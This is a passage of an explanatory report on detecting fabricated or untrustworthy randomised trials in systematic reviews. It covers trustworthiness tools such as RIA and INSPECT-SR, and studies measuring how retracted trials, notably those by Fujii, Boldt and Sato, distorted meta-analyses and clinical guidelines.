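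Reviewers first check whether a trial has been retracted and, if it has, exclude it immediately. If the trial has an expression of concern, they may exclude it, set it aside or keep it, depending on the concern.

Next they look for the trial in a public register and compare the registration date with the date the first patient enrolled. They exclude trials registered late or not at all. Registers were sometimes slow to publish new entries early in the pandemic, so they use the date the investigators submitted the entry. Weibel and colleagues value registration partly because international standards require registers to get third-party confirmation that a trial exists.

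The third domain is ethics approval. Reviewers look for the name of the committee, an approval number and a statement that patients gave written consent. If any of these is missing, they write to the investigators and exclude the trial if the investigators cannot supply it.

Reviewers then consider whether the authors worked in the country where the trial supposedly took place, and whether there were enough of them to run it. A randomised trial with a single author is a warning sign.

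In the methods domain, a trial report has to explain how the investigators assigned patients, not just describe the trial as "randomised". Groups of exactly equal size are suspicious unless the investigators used block randomisation, which keeps the numbers even.

Finally, reviewers judge whether the results are plausible. They ask whether the investigators could have recruited so many patients in the time available, whether the groups are too similar or too different, whether the totals add up, and whether the effect is believable. They look for text or data that also appear in other papers.

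Reviewers can usually settle questions about retraction, registration and ethics approval from documents. For the other three domains, Weibel and colleagues advise giving investigators the benefit of the doubt and not excluding a trial over a single concern. If a question remains unresolved, reviewers place the trial in "awaiting classification", an existing Cochrane category for studies that they cannot yet include or exclude. This avoids accusing the investigators but keeps the trial's data out of the meta-analysis, as exclusion would.

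### How many ivermectin trials failed

According to Bero's slides, the assessment excluded 7 of 18 eligible trials (39%), while Weibel and colleagues put the share at more than 40%. The review and its methods paper together show where both figures come from.

| Origin of the trial | Assessed | Excluded | Awaiting classification | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included in the 2021 review | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
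| Awaiting classification in 2021 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Found by the new search | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 11 | 3 | 11 |

The reviewers excluded 11 of the 25 trials they assessed, or 44%. Nine had no prospective registration, one had been retracted and one was not randomised. The figure of 18 seems to come from adding the seven trials dropped from the earlier version to the 11 in the new one, which leaves out seven others they assessed.

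The slides also contrast the 11 remaining trials, which showed no benefit, with an earlier claim from a different meta-analysis that "large reductions in death are possible". Cochrane's estimate for deaths in hospital patients was 0.60 (0.14 to 2.51) both before and after the assessment. According to Cochrane's *Ivermectin for preventing and treating COVID-19*, the evidence improved mainly for outpatients, because larger and better trials had appeared. Six trials with 2,860 participants gave a risk ratio for death of 0.77 (0.47 to 1.25), with moderate certainty. RIA probably made the review more credible but did not overturn its conclusion.

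### RIA across 23 Covid-19 reviews

The developers and their colleagues then tested RIA more widely in *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026). They selected 13 Cochrane reviews and 10 others on Covid-19 drugs and assessed all 206 eligible reports. A beginner and a more experienced reviewer rated each report separately, but they disagreed so often that the team brought in a senior reviewer to reassess much of the work.

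The table gives the final ratings and the agreement between the first two assessors. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Domain | No concern | Awaiting classification | Excluded | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction | 196 | 2 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Registration | 109 | 28 | 51 | 0.53 |
| Ethics approval | 75 | 62 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Author group | 129 | 8 | 0 | 0.52 |
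| Methods | 108 | 28 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Results | 108 | 28 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Overall | 57 | 79 | 59 | 0.50 |

The other 11 reports did not describe randomised trials, although reviewers had included them as such. Nine of the 11 came from a single review of anticoagulants.

Reviewers who relied on retractions alone would have removed eight trials, while those using RIA would have excluded 138. The team did not examine raw data or hospital records, so the study cannot show how many fabricated trials RIA catches or how many genuine ones it rejects.

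The two assessors agreed least on whether results were plausible, the domain closest to detecting invented data. They disagreed on 50 of the 102 trials they both rated in that domain. Overall, beginners passed only 8 of the 206 reports, experienced reviewers passed 39, and the final number passed was 57. Seven of the 14 trials in Cochrane's 2021 ivermectin review had passed in the 2022 update, but only three passed in the new study.

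A full assessment of one trial took a beginner about 27 minutes and an experienced reviewer about 21. For a review with 11 trials, the median here, that comes to almost nine hours of work if both assess every trial. Resolving disagreements and writing to investigators took additional time.

The team could recalculate 20 of the reviews' main results using only trials that passed. The interpretation changed for nine of them, usually because the estimate became less precise. Three of those nine had no trials left. These four examples, all for deaths, show how the results differed by drug.

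| Drug | All trials | Trials that passed RIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ivermectin | 0.50 (0.28 to 0.88), 12 trials | 0.33 (0.01 to 8.05), 1 trial |
| Colchicine (odds ratio) | 0.76 (0.53 to 1.07), 9 trials | 1.01 (0.93 to 1.10), 3 trials |
| Corticosteroids | 0.89 (0.80 to 1.00), 9 trials | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.97), 4 trials |
| Interleukin-6 blockers | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.95), 16 trials | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.91), 4 trials |

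Corticosteroids and interleukin-6 blockers, which reduce inflammation, became standard treatments for severe Covid-19, and they still showed a benefit after more than half the trials were excluded. This is encouraging, but it depended on large, well-documented trials that governments funded during the pandemic, and few fields have trials like these. For ivermectin, only one trial remained, and its results were compatible with almost any effect.

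### Three other checklists

Weibel and colleagues drew on two older tools. Alison Avenell and others who had exposed Sato's trials published one of them, REAPPRAISED, in *Nature* in 2020. It has 11 categories of questions, including ethics, authorship, plagiarism, manipulated images, statistical errors, duplicated data, and productivity, meaning whether the authors could plausibly have done so much research. REAPPRAISED applies to any kind of paper but has no cut-off for rejecting one.

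Cochrane's Pregnancy and Childbirth group developed a shorter screening tool for trials. Reviewers use it to check whether a trial's governance and baseline characteristics are trustworthy, whether the study was feasible and whether its results are plausible. In *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion for systematic reviews*, Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic (2023) applied the tool to 18 published Cochrane reviews of nutrition during and after pregnancy. They removed 95 of 375 trials, according to the preprint. They judged that six of the reviews needed updating because their conclusions or implications for practice or research had changed in important ways.

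The TRACT checklist was published in 2023, after RIA. Its 19 items cover governance, the author group, how the treatment was used, the timeframe, drop-outs, baseline characteristics and outcomes. Users rate each item as no concern, some concern or major concern.

| Tool | If the investigators did not register the trial in advance | If the trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| REAPPRAISED | One warning sign among many | The user decides |
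| Pregnancy and Childbirth tool | A concern, except for trials published before 2010 | Awaiting classification; excluded only if retracted |
| RIA | Exclusion | Exclusion or awaiting classification |
| TRACT | One of 19 items | A fuller investigation, including raw data, if most items are major concerns |

An unregistered trial with otherwise clean data could pass TRACT, be held indefinitely under the Pregnancy and Childbirth tool, and fail RIA. The tools also differ in how much they scrutinize the researchers. REAPPRAISED and TRACT both look at their other work, which would have helped in the cases of Boldt and Sato. Bero warns that some methods are unfair because they focus on an investigator's country or where a paper was published rather than on the study itself.

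Trustworthiness tools can also contradict the risk-of-bias assessment. Reviewers using RoB 2 count complete follow-up in a trial's favour. But in *Intratympanic gentamicin for Ménière's disease*, a Cochrane review on an inner-ear disorder, reviewers using the Pregnancy and Childbirth tool recorded a concern that three trials had lost no participants.

### Honest trials with missing paperwork

Registration and ethics documents are easy to check, but their absence is weak evidence of fabrication. CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials, did not require authors to mention ethics approval. In the 2026 study, the team wrote to investigators about 70 trials with unclear ethics approval. Twenty replied, and 17 of those replies were enough to clear the trial. Investigators with good answers were probably more likely to reply, so the proportion of genuine trials may be lower among the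 rest. Still, many of the 62 trials awaiting classification on ethics grounds may be genuine.

Strict rules on registration affect some kinds of trial more than others. Trials without prospective registration were more often small and single-centre, and older trials may have had no register to use. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* dates the registration requirements of medical journal editors and WHO to 2004 and 2005. The Ménière's reviewers had planned to exclude trials with unresolved concerns from their main analyses, then found such concerns in all but one of their gentamicin trials, typically because the original reports lacked information. For *Positive pressure therapy for Ménière's disease*, another review that used the same tool, investigators either did not reply or could no longer access their data.

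Weibel and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest using older trials only in secondary analyses, and the 2026 study states that missing registration does not show a trial's results to be false. They defend the rule because reviewers cannot check the planned outcomes or the recruitment dates without a dated record. This argument is strong for drug trials that began in 2020, when registration had been expected for 15 years, but much weaker for a small trial from 1998.

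The registration rule works best against fabricators who did not expect scrutiny, since a careful one can register a trial too. For instance, Elgazzar's team registered its trial only after posting the results, so RIA would have excluded it without anyone opening the data file.

There is still no agreement on whether missing registration should exclude a trial or only prompt a sensitivity analysis. When paperwork is the only problem, it seems better to publish the pooled result with and without the trial. Readers can then see how much the trial changes the result, and reviewers do not have to treat a poorly documented trial as fabricated.

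## How many reviews and guidelines retracted trials have affected

Checks such as RIA can keep untrustworthy trials out of new and updated reviews, but thousands of earlier reviews and guidelines were published without such checks. Nobody knows how many fabricated trials they contain. Retracted trials are much easier to count, because journals publish retraction notices and Retraction Watch collects them. Since 2022, several teams have traced which reviews and guidelines included retracted trials.

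### The first broad count

In *The impact of retracted randomised controlled trials on systematic reviews*, Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2022) searched the Retraction Watch database for titles containing "random" and confirmed 98 retracted trials. They found 335 systematic reviews and 25 guidelines that cited at least one of them. Of these 360 publications, 157 appeared after the retraction.

Citing a retracted trial can be harmless, for instance if reviewers only explain why they excluded it, so Kataoka and colleagues checked how each publication used the trial. Of the 157 published after the retraction, 86 used the trial as evidence, and 77 of those gave no warning. The median publication appeared 871 days after the retraction, so most authors had more than two years to notice it. None of the 77 had been corrected when the team checked in October 2021.

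The final journal version of the study by Kataoka and colleagues covered 587 reviews and guidelines, 43% of them published after the retraction, according to a published response to the later study by Xu and colleagues. Kataoka and colleagues searched only titles, so they probably missed many trials. They also didn't test whether any conclusion would change without the retracted trials, so their count is better evidence of carelessness than of wrong conclusions.

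### VITALITY Study I

In VITALITY Study I, published in the *BMJ* in April 2025, Xu and colleagues screened 12,542 records from the Retraction Watch database and confirmed 1,330 retracted trials. Investigators had registered only 249 of these, and Retraction Watch attributed 172 to paper mills. The team then searched the 82,398 citations of these trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one retracted trial.

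Sixty trained student volunteers, working in two independent groups, copied the numbers behind 4,095 meta-analyses. Three methodologists tried to reproduce each published result to within 0.01, using the original method. They succeeded for 3,902 (95%), then repeated each calculation without the retracted trials. They usually removed only one trial, and the median share of trials removed was one in six.

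| What changed without the retracted trials | Meta-analyses | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 392 | 8.4% (6.8% to 10.1%) |
| Statistical significance | 692 | 16.0% (14.2% to 17.9%) |
| Both | 218 | 3.9% (2.5% to 5.2%) |
| Either | 866 | 20.6% (18.5% to 22.8%) |
| Size of the effect, by more than 50% | 659 | 15.7% (13.5% to 17.9%) |

Xu and colleagues' percentages are lower than simple division gives. For example, 218 is 5.6% of 3,902, but they report 3.9%. One review can contribute many meta-analyses, and one trial can appear in many reviews, so they used a statistical model that keeps a few badly affected reviews from dominating the percentages. They estimate that about four in five meta-analyses kept both the direction and the statistical significance of their results.

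The 218 changes in direction and significance may include many meta-analyses that simply had no evidence left. In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial. Xu and colleagues treated this as a special case of a change in direction and significance, and one of their published examples is of this kind. If they counted all such cases, most of the 218 lost all their evidence, and perhaps only a few dozen were true reversals. A guideline panel would want to know about either problem, but losing every trial does not show that a drug thought to be helpful is harmful.

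Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38.3%) appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. Some may have been in press at the time, but the long gaps that Kataoka and colleagues measured suggest that most of the authors could have found the notice. The other 523 reviews appeared before any of their trials had been retracted, so their authors could have detected a problem only by assessing the trials themselves.

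### Why small meta-analyses change most

Meta-analyses with few trials were the most vulnerable. Those with 10 trials had 2.6 times the odds (1.29 to 5.38) of their result changing direction, compared with those that pooled 20 or more.

This follows from averaging the trials' results. Suppose that every genuine trial of a drug gives a risk ratio for death of 1.05, a slight harm, while one false trial gives 0.50, and that all the trials have equal weight.

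| Trials pooled, including the false one | Risk ratio with the false trial | Risk ratio without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 1.05 |

The drug appears to save lives when the false trial is one of five or one of ten. When there are 19 genuine trials, the false one still lowers the estimate but no longer reverses its direction.

Removing the retracted trials also reversed the direction of the result in 11.6% of meta-analyses of harms, compared with 8.0% of those of benefits. Serious side effects are usually rare, which makes the estimates imprecise, and slightly fewer trials report them (a median of six, compared with seven for benefits). A false trial may therefore do more to hide a side effect than to exaggerate a benefit. However, only a tenth of the meta-analyses concerned harms, so the figure for harms is less certain.

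### Changes that any missing trial could cause

Some of these changes would have happened whichever trials the team removed. Suppose six equally weighted trials give a pooled risk ratio of 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.99. One of the six, with a risk ratio of exactly 0.80, is retracted. The remaining five still give 0.80, but the interval widens to 0.64 to 1.01, so the result is no longer statistically significant even though the retracted trial had not distorted the estimate.

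Ben Mol, who investigates suspect trials in women's health, wrote in response to Xu and colleagues that a 16% change in significance might be expected from having fewer trials. He found the changes in direction and size more worrying.

The breakdown by reason for retraction suggests that Mol's caution should also apply to changes in direction. Removing trials retracted for data problems changed the direction of 8.5% of meta-analyses and the significance of 15.7%. If false data were the main cause of these changes, removing trials retracted for other reasons should have had less effect. The paper's figures for those trials are identical to its figures for benefit outcomes, including the confidence intervals, so someone probably copied them by mistake. But the averages for all meta-analyses, 8.4% and 16.0%, are so close to the figures for data problems that the correct figures for other reasons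 can't be very different.

A fairer test would remove sound trials at random from the same meta-analyses and count how often the results changed. The amount by which 16.0% exceeded that rate would be the distortion due to retracted trials. Until someone does this, the 16.0% is better read as the share of conclusions that depended on retracted trials than as the share that false data had made wrong.

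### Thirteen meta-analyses per trial, or three

Xu and colleagues looked for affected guidelines only among those that cited the 68 reviews containing the 218 meta-analyses. They found 157 guideline documents in English, of which 89 were formal guidelines and 42 were consensus statements. The rest were position statements, practice bulletins and committee opinions. The publishers included WHO and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres.

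The paper summarises the spread as a chain in which one retracted trial contaminates up to 13 meta-analyses in three reviews, and each review then contaminates about three guidelines. The first step applies only to the 312 trials (23.5%) that entered a meta-analysis. The team found no meta-analyses that included the other 1,018.

| | Average for the 312 pooled trials | Average for all 1,330 retracted trials |
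|---|---|---|
| Meta-analyses (4,095) | 13.1 | 3.1 |
| Systematic reviews (847) | 2.7 | 0.6 |

The figure of three guidelines per review comes from only the 68 most distorted of the 847 reviews, so it can't be multiplied by the number of reviews per trial to get nine guidelines per trial, as some have done. Dividing 157 documents by 68 reviews also gives 2.3, not three. The higher figure may include documents more than once if they cite several of the reviews.

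A guideline can also cite a distorted review without basing any advice on the distorted result. Na He, a clinical pharmacist in Beijing, and two colleagues made this objection in the BMJ's *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*. Guideline panels also consider the certainty of the evidence, other outcomes and patients' values, so one flawed trial may not affect their advice. He and colleagues suggested giving more weight to distorted results on deaths or serious illness than to those on minor outcomes.

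### Four examples from the study

The paper's own examples support this objection.

| Comparison and outcome | With retracted trials | Without them | Use in a guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droperidol against granisetron: nausea (risk ratio) | 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77), 19 trials | 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33), 3 trials | Guideline cited the review but did not use this result |
| Placebo against droperidol: dizziness (risk ratio) | 1.01 (0.40 to 2.54), 8 trials | No trials left | General statement that anti-nausea drugs are safe |
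| Letrozole against clomiphene: number of dominant follicles (mean difference) | −0.40 (−1.68 to 0.89), 4 trials | 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23), 3 trials | Advice against using letrozole's drug class alone in unexplained infertility |
| ACE inhibitors against placebo: walking distance (mean difference) | 126 (−95 to 346), 4 trials | −47 (−71 to −24), 2 trials | No guideline found |

Droperidol and granisetron both prevent nausea after surgery. The first two results come from a 2006 review by John Carlisle, who later exposed Fujii's trials. Most of the 16 retracted trials in the first comparison were probably Fujii's. With the retracted trials included, patients on droperidol had clearly more nausea than those on granisetron. Without them, the estimate slightly favours droperidol, but the interval extends to 1.33, almost as high as the original estimate. The three remaining trials are too few to show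 which drug works better.

The Society for Ambulatory Anesthesia cited this review in its 2014 guideline but did not use the comparison. The guideline did describe the safety of anti-nausea drugs as well established, partly because of the "huge amount of clinical data available". Every trial in the review's meta-analysis of droperidol and dizziness was later retracted.

Letrozole and clomiphene are drugs that stimulate the ovaries. In 2019 the Canadian Fertility and Andrology Society advised against offering aromatase inhibitors, the class that includes letrozole, on their own to couples with unexplained infertility, on the grounds that they had no benefit over clomiphene. Removing one retracted trial changes an uncertain difference between the two drugs into a small but precise advantage for letrozole of a fifth of a dominant follicle (one that is likely to release an egg). A retracted trial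 can therefore hide a difference as well as create one. But this advantage doesn't show that letrozole leads to more pregnancies, and the panel might well have given the same advice without that trial.

Only the letrozole example links a distorted result to advice about the same treatment, and even that advice may have been right. Many of the 157 documents probably contain no recommendation that would change.

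On the other hand, the search missed guidelines in other languages and those that cited retracted trials directly. In 474 meta-analyses, the result gained or lost statistical significance without changing direction, and the search left out the reviews containing them unless another result qualified. The vitamin K analysis behind Japan's osteoporosis guideline would not have qualified, because without Sato's trials it lost significance but kept its direction. The number of misled guidelines could therefore be higher or lower than 157. Finding out would require reading the recommendations one by one, as Avenell and colleagues did for Sato's trials.

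### Reviews in leading journals

In a smaller study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, another team, led by Graña Possamai, examined reviews published in the 25 most cited medical journals between January 2013 and April 2024. *Retracted articles continue to do harm*, an editorial in the French drug bulletin *Prescrire*, reports that 61 reviews had pooled at least one retracted study. The team set aside 11 that their journals had corrected or retracted, then recalculated the 166 meta-analyses on which the other 50 based their conclusions.

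| | Xu and colleagues | Graña Possamai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analyses recalculated | 3,902 | 166 |
| Statistical significance changed | 16.0% | 11% |
| Effect changed by about half or more | 15.7% | 7% |
| Reviews published after a retraction | 38% of 847 | 26% of 50 |

All three percentages are lower in the leading journals. One likely reason is that Graña Possamai and colleagues recalculated only the analyses behind each review's conclusions, while Xu and colleagues also included secondary outcomes and subgroups, which tend to contain fewer trials. Editors and reviewers at these journals may also check more carefully. Even so, 13 of the 50 reviews included a study that was already retracted.

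Cochrane groups wrote 36 of the 50 reviews. This probably reflects how many reviews Cochrane publishes more than how carefully it checks them. In the wider VITALITY sample, only 17% of the affected meta-analyses came from Cochrane reviews.

### Six authors and a fifth of the retracted trials

In *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions*, Lyu, Matbouriahi and colleagues (2026) checked Xu and colleagues' public list of retracted trials for those co-authored by the 30 researchers with the most retractions. Six of the 30 had co-authored 290 of the 1,330 trials (22%) between them. Fujii had co-authored 121 and Boldt 119. The others were Yuhji Saitoh, Sato, Jun Iwamoto and Hironobu Ueshima.

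| Median | Trials by the six authors (290) | Other retracted trials (1,040) |
|---|---|---|
| Year of publication | 2000 | 2020 |
| Year of retraction | 2013 | 2023 |
| Time to retraction | 14 years | 16 months |
| Citations | 21 | 5 |

The overall median of 21 months to retraction is therefore not typical of either group. Reviewers could pool the six authors' trials, and panels could cite them, for many years. Most of the others were retracted soon after publication, before many reviews could use them. Lyu and colleagues counted citations, not meta-analyses, but the older trials probably account for more than their share of the distorted reviews. If so, the VITALITY results are a better measure of the lasting effect of a few prolific fabricators than of the likely effect of recent paper-mill output, which is growing.

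Five of the six were also among the most cited scientists in the world over their careers, so a reviewer who trusted an author's reputation would have been misled. Investigators have searched these authors' work unusually thoroughly. By 2019, according to an analysis that Lyu and colleagues cite, only 9% of the papers by such authors that qualified for retraction had not been retracted. The concentration in two specialties, anaesthesia and hormone and bone research, may mean that other specialties have fewer fabricators, or just that fewer people have looked for them there.

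A reviewer could use this concentration by checking whether any author of a trial has many retractions. Zaw, Heathers and Meyerowitz-Katz (2026), in *Research integrity within systematic reviews*, searched 9,323 Cochrane reviews for 281 names with at least 24 entries each in the Retraction Watch database. They reported that 32 reviews (0.3%) had included some of these researchers' studies in their analyses and 57 (0.6%) had cited some without analysing them, with 8 reviews doing both.

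These totals are unreliable. The list behind the 57 contains only about 30 different reviews. One of them, on Covid-19's effects on the heart, appears 24 times, once for each matching name. The 32 also seem to include repeats, since one review on preventing falls appears under three authors. Many of the names, such as Wei Li and Yan Liu, are very common, so some matches may be wrong even though Zaw and colleagues cross-checked similar names.

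The search also seems to have missed reviews. Fujii is not on the list of authors whose studies Cochrane reviewers had included, although Carlisle's 2006 review of anti-nausea drugs was a Cochrane review. The threshold of 24 entries also excludes every fabricator with a shorter record.

Zaw and colleagues counted 42 cases in which reviewers had excluded a study by one of these authors, generally because it did not fit the review's question. They suspect that some reviewers distrusted the author but felt unable to say so. Of the 32 reviews that included such studies, six had a sensitivity analysis, and only one of those six did it because of the authors' reliability. The team updating the falls review kept a retracted study even after a peer reviewer pointed it out. They replied that the study was not central to their conclusions and that removing it could introduce discrepancies into a large,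 stable review. They might have been right about the conclusions, but a sensitivity analysis would have let readers check.

An author's record can only be a reason to look closer at a paper. Zaw and colleagues call it outrageous to trust an unretracted paper by Boldt, and equally outrageous to reject a large group's paper because one member has a single retraction. They don't propose a cut-off between these extremes.

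### Papers from an invented research network

Paper-mill articles can also reach guidelines without passing through a meta-analysis. In 2019, researchers in several countries began to list the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network as an affiliation. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes the network as a scheme for selling authorship, with no real group of scientists behind it. In *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, McIntosh (2026) followed nearly 2,000 publications linked to the network. Clinical guidelines cited 12 of them, policy documents cited 57, and patents cited 480.

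Twelve papers out of nearly 2,000 is about 0.6%, and the papers were not necessarily trials. The total is also puzzlingly high. Digital Science's *taxpayers money awarded to researchers associated with fictitious network* (2025), a report on McIntosh's earlier analysis, counts just over 120 publications that named the network between 2019 and 2022, with 331 authors. The larger set may include the same people's other work, so many of the papers may have had nothing to do with the scheme. A sold place on an author list also doesn't prove that the data are false. The 12 citations are therefore weak evidence that the network misled any guideline panel.

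The analysis is still useful because McIntosh did not start from retractions. *Beyond Retractions* (2026), another study of the network, describes retractions and action by institutions as only a partial remedy. A search like the one Xu and colleagues used would miss every paper from the network that journals have not retracted. McIntosh also found that more than 90% of the 278 authors traced kept publishing after the scheme was exposed in 2022, so reviewers may well see their names on later papers.

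### False trials without retractions, and retractions without false data

Avenell and colleagues had first-hand evidence of how many suspect trials a count of retractions can miss. In a response to Xu and colleagues, they described 172 trials, all from one research group, that they had reported to the journals in July 2019. Their concerns included treatment groups that randomisation could not have produced, implausible numbers of dropouts, and registry entries that contradicted the published reports. More than five years later, they checked the 157 trials that Web of Science covers.

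| | Trials | Citations in reviews, guidelines and consensus statements |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted | 22 | 289 |
| Not retracted | 135 | 1,989 |

A study limited to retracted trials would miss 87% of these citations. The unretracted trials had slightly more citations each than the retracted ones, so journals had not dealt with the most influential trials first. All 172 trials come from one group, which Avenell and colleagues chose because its work was suspicious, and they have not proved that every trial is false. Boldt's and Fujii's trials, by contrast, dominate the retraction counts because institutions investigated them and most journals eventually acted.

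In the same set of responses, Mol estimated that 25% to 40% of randomised trials are not trustworthy enough to include in a review. This range comes from assessments such as those by Weeks, Weibel and Carlisle. Trials could fail these assessments because of missing paperwork or honest errors, so the proportion of fabricated trials is probably lower. Even if only a small fraction of the untrustworthy trials were fabricated, there would be far more of them worldwide than the 1,330 that have been retracted. Mol had reported more than 100 of those 1,330 to journals, with students' help, and complained that retraction depends on individual whistleblowers. Florian Naudet, a French researcher, gave the example of two studies of the medicinal plant Artemisia in which patients appeared to be cloned. Journals took nearly two years to retract the studies, and the people who reported the problem received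 legal threats.

The counts also include retracted trials whose data may be sound. Retraction Watch recorded a data problem for 942 of the 1,330 trials (71%). Journals retracted the other 388 for other reasons, which can include missing ethics approval. Some of those trials may contain false data that nobody looked for, as Boldt's case suggests, but others probably measured real patients correctly. Cochrane's policy is to exclude every retracted trial, whether or not its data are sound. Excluding a trial that lacked ethics approval may be right in principle, but if its data were sound, the pooled estimate becomes less precise and possibly less accurate.

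## INSPECT-SR and routine screening of trials, 2022 to 2026

By 2023 reviewers had several trustworthiness tools, and a trial could pass one and fail another. None of the designers had tried a wide range of checks before deciding which to include. Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, led an international project to do this. The resulting tool, INSPECT-SR, appeared in the *BMJ* on 24 September 2026. Cochrane endorsed the tool for its own reviews, but its announcement, *New tool helps researchers spot problematic trials before they distort evidence*, did not mention any requirement to use it.

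### Trying out 72 checks on 95 trials

*Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* describes five planned stages: collecting possible checks, trying them out, polling experts, choosing the best checks in meetings, and testing a draft. Earlier research and a survey of experts by Wilkinson and colleagues produced a list of 116 checks. Forty of these required individual participant data, so the INSPECT-SR team set them aside for a separate tool. Another four were impractical to test.

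In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025), volunteers applied the remaining 72 checks to 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews. The volunteers knew how to evaluate trials but did not need any experience of investigating fraud. After the checks, they had some concerns about the authenticity of 24 trials (25%) and serious concerns about 6 (6%). Only two of these 30 trials had a retraction notice or an expression of concern.

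Removing all 30 trials would have left 11 of the 50 meta-analyses (22%) with no trials. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the team had limited its workload by choosing only analyses with five trials or fewer, and 27 of the 50 contained a single trial. If about 32% of trials raise concerns, eight or nine of those 27 would be expected to lose their only trial, which would account for most of the 11.

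The volunteers' concerns showed no clear relation to the reviews' risk-of-bias ratings. In the only association found, volunteers were more often worried about trials that reviewers had rated at low or unclear risk for allocation concealment than about those rated at high risk, the opposite of what would be expected. This may be because fabricators describe concealment well, but it could also be chance. The comparison with GRADE was too imprecise to show whether the two were related (odds ratio 0.68, confidence interval 0.39 to 1.17).

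Some of the concerns were probably unjustified, because volunteers often misunderstood the statistical checks. For instance, 28% of trials failed or possibly failed a check on whether baseline measurements varied by similar amounts in each group, but the recommended test gives false alarms when data are skewed, as many medical measurements are. About a fifth of trials failed or possibly failed a check on the statistical tests of outcomes, in some cases perhaps only because volunteers recalculated p-values from rounded averages. In almost half of the reviews, the assessor also knew little or nothing about the medical topic. The 32% therefore better reflects how often a careful non-specialist becomes suspicious than how many trials are false.

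The exercise also showed that nobody could use the full list routinely, because 42% of the trials took more than three hours each.

### Choosing the final checks

The team next ran a Delphi survey, in which participants rate a list of items, see a summary of everyone's ratings, and rate the items again. The October 2025 preprint by Wilkinson and colleagues reports that 148 people completed the first round and 134 the second, between November 2023 and April 2024. They scored 69 checks from 1 to 9 for usefulness and for feasibility. A check passed if at least 80% of participants rated its usefulness 7 or higher in the second round, and 29 checks passed. Feasibility scores did not affect whether a check passed.

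In June and July 2024 the team held eight online meetings, two for each group of checks so that people in different time zones could attend. Participants saw the results of the earlier stages and voted anonymously. The paired meetings produced different results for four checks, which went to a further vote, and 21 checks were kept. This process identified the checks that experts support but could not measure how well they separate false trials from real ones.

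### Four domains and 21 checks

The table condenses the current wording in Kirkham's *INSPECT-SR Guidance*, the tool's online manual.

| Domain | What reviewers check |
|---|---|
| Post-publication notices (3 checks) | Retraction of the trial; expressions of concern or similar notices; notices on the team's other studies |
| Conduct, governance and transparency (5) | Ethics approval; late or missing registration; mismatches between registration and publication; implausible recruitment; whether the team could have run the trial with the methods and resources it reported |
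| Text and figures (2) | Duplicated text or tables, or text that does not fit the study; manipulated or duplicated figures |
| Results (11) | Data that conflict with the eligibility criteria; group sizes that do not fit the allocation method; implausible baseline data; discrepancies between text, tables and figures; implausible drop-out numbers; inconsistent participant numbers; implausible outcomes; impossible means and variances; statistical errors; other contradictions; inconsistencies between publications about the trial |

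INSPECT-SR starts with the quickest checks, which include looking for retraction notices on the trial and on the team's other studies. In 2013, a reviewer would have found no notice on one of Boldt's older starch trials, but would have found dozens on his team's other studies.

Elgazzar's ivermectin trial would have raised a concern in the second domain because it was registered late. Judging whether recruitment is plausible takes some medical knowledge. For example, a hospital with 5,000 births a year should see about five cases a year of a complication that affects one birth in 1,000. If it reports enrolling 300 women with that complication in one year, that is about 60 times the expected number.

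Text that does not fit the study, such as a mention of pregnancy tests in a report on prostate cancer, often comes from copying. The three overlapping reports on exercise and heart failure that Mvududu audited would raise concerns in the third and fourth domains.

Several of the results checks need only simple arithmetic. Suppose a trial admits only people over 60 and reports that its 100 patients had a mean age of 62 with a standard deviation of 10. Because the mean is so close to the minimum, a standard deviation that large would require some patients to be over 110.

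Group sizes need more careful interpretation. If investigators assign 200 patients by the equivalent of tossing a coin, they will get exactly 100 in each group about 6% of the time, so one even split is weak evidence of a problem. The probability of five such splits in a row from the same team is below one in a million, unless the team used a method that keeps the groups equal.

None of the 21 checks concerns the country where a trial took place or the journal that published it. The guidance also warns against penalising trials that recruited fewer patients than planned, a criterion some other tools use.

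### From answers to a decision

Reviewers answer each check with "yes", "no", "unclear" or "not applicable", where "yes" means a possible problem. They then judge each domain as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. Unlike RoB 2, INSPECT-SR has no algorithm for this step, and no set number of "yes" answers determines the judgement. A retraction usually justifies a judgement of serious concerns, but a single typing error in a table normally does not.

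The overall judgement should be at least as severe as the judgement for the worst domain. Serious concerns in one domain therefore mean serious concerns overall, and reviewers can stop the assessment there. They may also decide that some concerns in several domains add up to serious concerns about the trial.

Reviewers exclude trials that raise serious concerns. They keep trials that raise some concerns but run a sensitivity analysis, for example by comparing the pooled effect with and without them. If both of the modest fabrications in the earlier example raised some concerns, reviewers would report a risk ratio of 0.86 with them and 1.00 without them. A guideline panel would at least learn that the benefit depends entirely on two doubtful trials. The preprint does not specify which estimate the panel should treat as the main result.

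INSPECT-SR has no algorithm, so reviewers can consider how serious a problem is and whether it has an innocent explanation, which a points system would handle badly. But two careful teams can reach different judgements on the same trial. Even with RIA, a more rigid tool, assessors hardly agreed on whether results were plausible. INSPECT-SR has 11 checks on results, so it may have the same problem. Wilkinson and colleagues try to limit such disagreement by recommending that at least one of the two independent reviewers know the medical field, and that the reviewers publish their reasons.

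### About 30 hours for 20 trials

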